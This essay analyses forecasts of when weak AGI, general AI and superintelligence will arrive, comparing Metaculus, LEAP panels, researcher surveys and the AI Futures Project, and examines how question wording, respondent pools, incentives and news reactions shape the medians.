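| Forecaster | When | Event | Median |
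| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Metaculus users | July 2026 | Weak AGI: one system passes four tests | 3 September 2027 |
| Metaculus users | July 2026 | General AI: harder tests, including robotics | 8 November 2030 |
| Lifland and colleagues | August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027, January 2029 and January 2030 (one for each forecaster) |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher, if nobody deliberately slows development | Probably during 2027 |
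| State of AI Report | October 2026 | "AGI", undefined | 2027 (a prediction, not a median) |
| LEAP superforecasters | April to May 2026 | Panel agrees that AI outperforms strong professionals at nearly all non-physical work | 2047, if before 2100 |
| LEAP experts | April to May 2026 | Same as above | 2050, if before 2100 |
| AI researchers | 2023 | AI does every task better and more cheaply | 2047 |
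| AI researchers | 2023 | Machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply | 2116 |

### How much do definitions matter?

We can separate the effect of definitions from that of people by comparing the same group's answers to different questions. The two Metaculus questions have a similar number of forecasters, many of whom probably answered both, and the median forecasts are just over three years apart. That is a plausible amount of extra time for the robotics and the harder tests.

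The AI researchers' median forecast was 2047 for AI doing every task, but 2116 for machines being able to do every occupation. These dates should be close together, because occupations consist of tasks. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* attributes the later date to the time needed for economic deployment, but AI Impacts asked when machines "could be built" to do the work, not when employers would use them. The 69-year gap therefore seems to come mainly from how people react to the wording, which is a good reason not to take either date too literally.

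These answers can also change quickly. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the median date by which AI could do every task moved 13 years earlier, and the median date for every occupation moved 48 years earlier.

### How much does it matter who answers?

The LEAP experts and superforecasters answered the same AGI question, and their medians were only three years apart. Within the expert group, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes about half of the variation in forecasts to disagreement between experts and the other half to each expert's own uncertainty. This split covers all of the panel's questions, not only those about AGI, but it suggests that a median can hide much larger disagreement within a group.

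The three forecasters at the AI Futures Project disagreed even though they worked together and used the same model. In August their medians for the Automated Coder were more than two years apart. A simple version of their method shows how this can happen. It starts from "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. If uplift minus one doubles every *d* months, the wait for an Automated Coder is:

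months = d × log₂((U − 1) / (u − 1))

Here *u* is today's uplift and *U* is the uplift at which an Automated Coder exists. Daniel Kokotajlo estimated *u* = 2, *U* = 20 and *d* = 5 months. With these values, reaching *U* takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, which gives a date of May 2028. Surveys of Anthropic's employees suggested that *d* might be 3.5 months, which gives November 2027. If *d* were 8 months, the date would be about June 2029. People can reasonably disagree about *d*, because their estimates depend on how far they trust employees' reports of their own productivity.

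Forecasts differ most between communities. Lifland and colleagues also forecast AI that beats top human experts at virtually all tasks and can automate all white-collar work. This is roughly as demanding as LEAP's definition of AGI, apart from LEAP's conditions on price and availability. In November 2026 they gave it a 35 to 65 per cent chance of arriving before 2028, whereas the median LEAP expert had given AGI a 25 per cent chance of arriving by 2039, even assuming that it would arrive before 2100.

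Part of this gap exists because the LEAP survey closed six months earlier. The AI Futures Project also assumed that nobody would deliberately slow development. But neither difference seems large enough to explain a gap of about two decades, so most of it probably comes from who answered.

*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found a similar divide by asking both American adults and Anthropic's staff whether AI would be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Among the public, 39 per cent expected this, compared with 91 per cent of the staff. Staff can see unreleased models, which is a good reason to take their forecasts seriously. But people who expect rapid progress are more likely to join an AI company, and the company benefits if others believe them.

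Different definitions can therefore explain why Metaculus has one date in 2027 and another in 2030, but not why some forecasters expect office work to be automated within about a year and others expect it around mid-century. Measuring exactly how much of the gap comes from definitions and how much from disagreement among forecasters would require every group to answer every question at the same time, which no survey in the table did.

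### From weak AGI to superintelligence

Metaculus also asks how many months will pass between the creation of weak AGI and the first superintelligent AI, which broadly means a system better than people at nearly everything. The median forecast among 357 forecasters was 28.1 months, with an interquartile range of 8.45 to 117 months (almost ten years).

Adding 28.1 months to the median weak AGI date does not give a reliable median date for superintelligence, because medians do not usually add. The sum is early January 2030, ten months before the median for general AI. That order would be odd, since a superintelligence should be able to do nearly everything a general AI can. The different forecasters for each question could also explain some of the discrepancy.

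Suppose weak AGI is equally likely to be 1, 2 or 9 years away, and superintelligence is equally likely to follow 1, 2 or 9 years later. Each wait has a median of 2 years. The nine equally likely combinations have totals of 2, 3, 3, 4, 10, 10, 11, 11 and 18 years. The median total is 10 years, rather than the 4 years you get by adding the two medians, because five of the nine combinations include at least one 9-year wait.

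The Metaculus forecasts are skewed in the same way. If the wait for weak AGI and the interval from then to superintelligence are independent, a rough calculation from the published quartiles gives a median date for superintelligence of around 2032. If an earlier weak AGI always meant a shorter interval, adding the two medians would give the median date, January 2030.

Weak AGI could also be recognised late only because nobody runs the Atari test. AI would keep improving in the meantime, so less progress would then be needed to reach superintelligence.

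The interval depends heavily on whether AI can speed up AI research. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a pilot study in which forecasters estimated the chance that AI would soon progress as much in two years as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median estimate was 20 per cent among experts in AI forecasting and 8 per cent among superforecasters. The estimate (presumably the superforecasters') rose to 18 per cent if AI could outperform human researchers on month-long projects.

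This scenario looks less remote after a November 2026 report by METR, which Lifland and colleagues summarise. METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate, and would not have been surprised by any multiple from 1.3 to 3. Only the top of that range matches the speed in the pilot study, and Anthropic would have to sustain it for two years, but a doubling is still a large step towards that speed. The median of 28.1 months predates the report.

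### A forecast without a score

The weak AGI question does not appear to have resolved. The Metaculus page with the July forecasts marks settled questions "Resolved" but still shows a range of possible dates for weak AGI, and no ruling since then appears to be public. The forecast therefore has no score, and its reliability has to be judged from other evidence.

If a panel eventually accepts GPT-6 Astra and records its release date, 3 September 2026, the early 2020 median of 2050 will have been more than 23 years too late and the spring 2022 median 16 years too late. But the spring 2023 median of January 2026 will have been only eight months too early, and the July 2026 median exactly a year too late.

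If the question instead stays open until a system qualifies in 2030, the 2023 forecast will have been at least four years too early and the July 2026 forecast more than two. We therefore can't yet say whether Metaculus forecasters' recent dates for weak AGI are too early or too late. The forecasts from 2020 and 2022 look much too late in either case.

### What happened to other AI forecasts

Todd compared several sets of predictions with what had happened by October 2026: his own March 2025 article, forecasts from the LEAP panel (which he joined that August), a December 2024 survey of AI researchers, and *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's scenario of very rapid progress. The table gives some of his results.

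| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score on FrontierMath | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030 | 40% at the end of 2025; 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
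| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a problem like the Millennium Prize Problems | AI researchers: about 2054 | Computer-checked proof in September 2026 |

Todd's forecasts for the two benchmarks were more optimistic than most, so the typical panellist's forecasts were even further off. In the third row, task length means the time a human expert would need. When the LEAP panel answered that question in spring 2026, the best score was 1.5 hours. METR published a score of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview three days before the survey closed.

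Company leaders, unlike the public, superforecasters and AI experts, mostly expected too much, but Todd found that the leaders' errors were small. He suggests that a good rule would have been to expect anything the leaders promised in six months to take six to 18 months. Progress was 70 to 90 per cent as fast as in *AI 2027*, which many readers had considered extreme.

This is useful evidence but not a formal score. Todd chose which forecasts to discuss, and several of the errors probably have the same cause. He explains that in early 2025 nobody could tell whether a recent acceleration in AI would continue. People who expected it to fade would have underestimated growth in mathematical ability, programming ability and revenue, so six wrong forecasts may largely reflect that one mistake.

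Most forecasters expected AI to have little effect on economic growth and employment by now, and Todd agrees that it has not had large effects. They underestimated what AI could do but were right that the economy would take longer to change. The weak AGI date depends on when a system gains the ability and how long it then takes for somebody to test it and accept the result. Forecasters could expect the ability too late and underestimate the time for testing and acceptance, in which case their errors would partly cancel out.

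### An earlier tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* used a more systematic method. Between June and October 2022, the institute asked 169 superforecasters and subject experts to predict risks from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The tournament rewarded accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. By mid-2025, 38 of the shorter-term questions had answers, so the institute could compare the two groups' accuracy.

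Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Both groups underestimated progress in AI, superforecasters more than experts, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Language models scored much higher than expected on three benchmarks: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (exam questions from many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts).

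The participants made these forecasts before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so one big surprise could explain their error. But the same error occurred again in 2025, which makes bad luck a less convincing explanation. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) calls AI "a forecasting anomaly" because methods that work well on other subjects seem to fail on it. He reports that in summer 2026 the best human and AI forecasters gave AI a 5 per cent chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem that year. In September an OpenAI model produced a computer-checked proof for one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem. Alexander adds that some experts do not think there is a general problem with forecasting AI.

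This record does not justify moving every AGI date earlier. The people in these studies mostly expected slower progress than Metaculus users did, so a correction that suits a superforecaster's date of 2047 could be far too large for a date of 2027. The results also concern benchmarks and discoveries, whereas the weak AGI question may need a panel to decide whether a "unified" system has learned an Atari game.

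The State of AI Report has graded 69 of its own predictions since 2018, counting 33 as correct, 13 as partly correct and 23 as wrong. Only two of the ten it made in 2025 were fully correct. A hit rate of 48 per cent is respectable because many of the predictions were deliberately bold, but it does not mean that "AGI 2027" has a 48 per cent chance of coming true. That prediction does not define AGI, so the report's graders will also have to decide what would count.

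### Do forecasters read the rules?

Someone who sees the words "weakly general AI" may enter a date without reading the question's criteria, which include Winograd schemas and *Montezuma's Revenge*. They might choose a date that is too early if they think today's chatbots already qualify, or far too late if they imagine a system that can do any job.

Even professional surveys have this problem. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* examines a question about whether AI progress would be slow, moderate or rapid. Respondents appeared to be giving the probability of rapid progress, but the question was actually what percentage of LEAP panellists would choose "rapid" in 2030. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance of rapid progress, and everyone on the panel will correctly recognise whether it has happened. The percentage choosing "rapid" will then be either 100 or 0, with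 0 more likely. Someone who entered 30 would have given the probability of rapid progress instead of predicting the panel's responses.

The essay argues that respondents probably misread the question, which was long and complex. LEAP's organisers corrected their description of the question but said the problem did not affect their main findings. They also defended asking about the panel's future opinion, saying that a forecast needs an outcome somebody can score.

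In the year to June 2026, Metaculus's weak AGI date moved later, while its general AI date moved earlier over most of the same period. This is the best evidence that users pay attention to the wording of the questions, because people who saw the two as the same vague prediction would probably have moved both dates in the same direction. The weak AGI question also has 682 comments, and regular users know that the wording can decide whether their forecasts are right.

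It would also be enough for the most active users to read the rules, since a few dozen recent forecasts make up half the weight in the median. But we can't tell whether those users are the careful ones. Metaculus could find out by showing some forecasters a summary of the four tests just before they enter a date and comparing their answers with everyone else's.

### Do distant questions reward accuracy?

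A forecaster who correctly predicts 2050 can't be proved right until then. The reward for accuracy on the weak AGI question is tiny, because Metaculus averages scores over a period that ends in 2200. Forecasters might therefore do little research, or choose a date that makes them look sensible to their friends.

The 2022 tournament rewarded accuracy, and the questions that the institute scored had answers within about three years, yet participants still underestimated AI. Weak rewards are therefore unlikely to be the main cause of this error, which is the main one in these forecasts, but they could still explain why some users leave old forecasts in place for months.

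Reputation can also partly replace points as an incentive for accuracy. The AI Futures Project publishes each forecaster's dates by name, and in November its members wrote at length about why their model had been wrong. Most Metaculus users have less reputation at stake, because nobody outside the site is likely to notice if one of 1,800 people made a bad forecast for weak AGI.

### Does the crowd just follow the news?

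Dates for AGI tend to move after dramatic announcements, so forecasters can appear to be reacting to headlines. In November 2026, many forecasters moved their dates after METR's report on Anthropic, which the AI Futures Project called the biggest single reason for its new forecast. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agreed that dates should move earlier but complained that people were correcting their "failure to update previously", since AI companies had already described much of the acceleration. He also worried that some were now overreacting.

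Forecasts should respond to new evidence, but a response that forecasters could have predicted is a problem. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 30 per cent chance and a report is due next month. If the report is equally likely to raise the forecast to 50 per cent or lower it to 10, then 30 is right for now. If the forecaster already knows that the report will raise it to 50, they should say 50 today.

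By this standard, the AI Futures Project had a good reason to make a large change. It estimated that AI had increased the pace of progress 1.7-fold. Less than three months earlier, under even its most aggressive model, the chance of an increase that large by November was less than 4 per cent. However, METR's estimate was very uncertain, and a true figure near the bottom of its range would have justified a much smaller change.

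The weak AGI median gives mixed evidence about whether forecasters overreact. If they regularly did, their dates would tend to swing back after large moves. The median did move later after reaching 2025, but it would also have done so if forecasters were only adjusting for time passing without a ruling.
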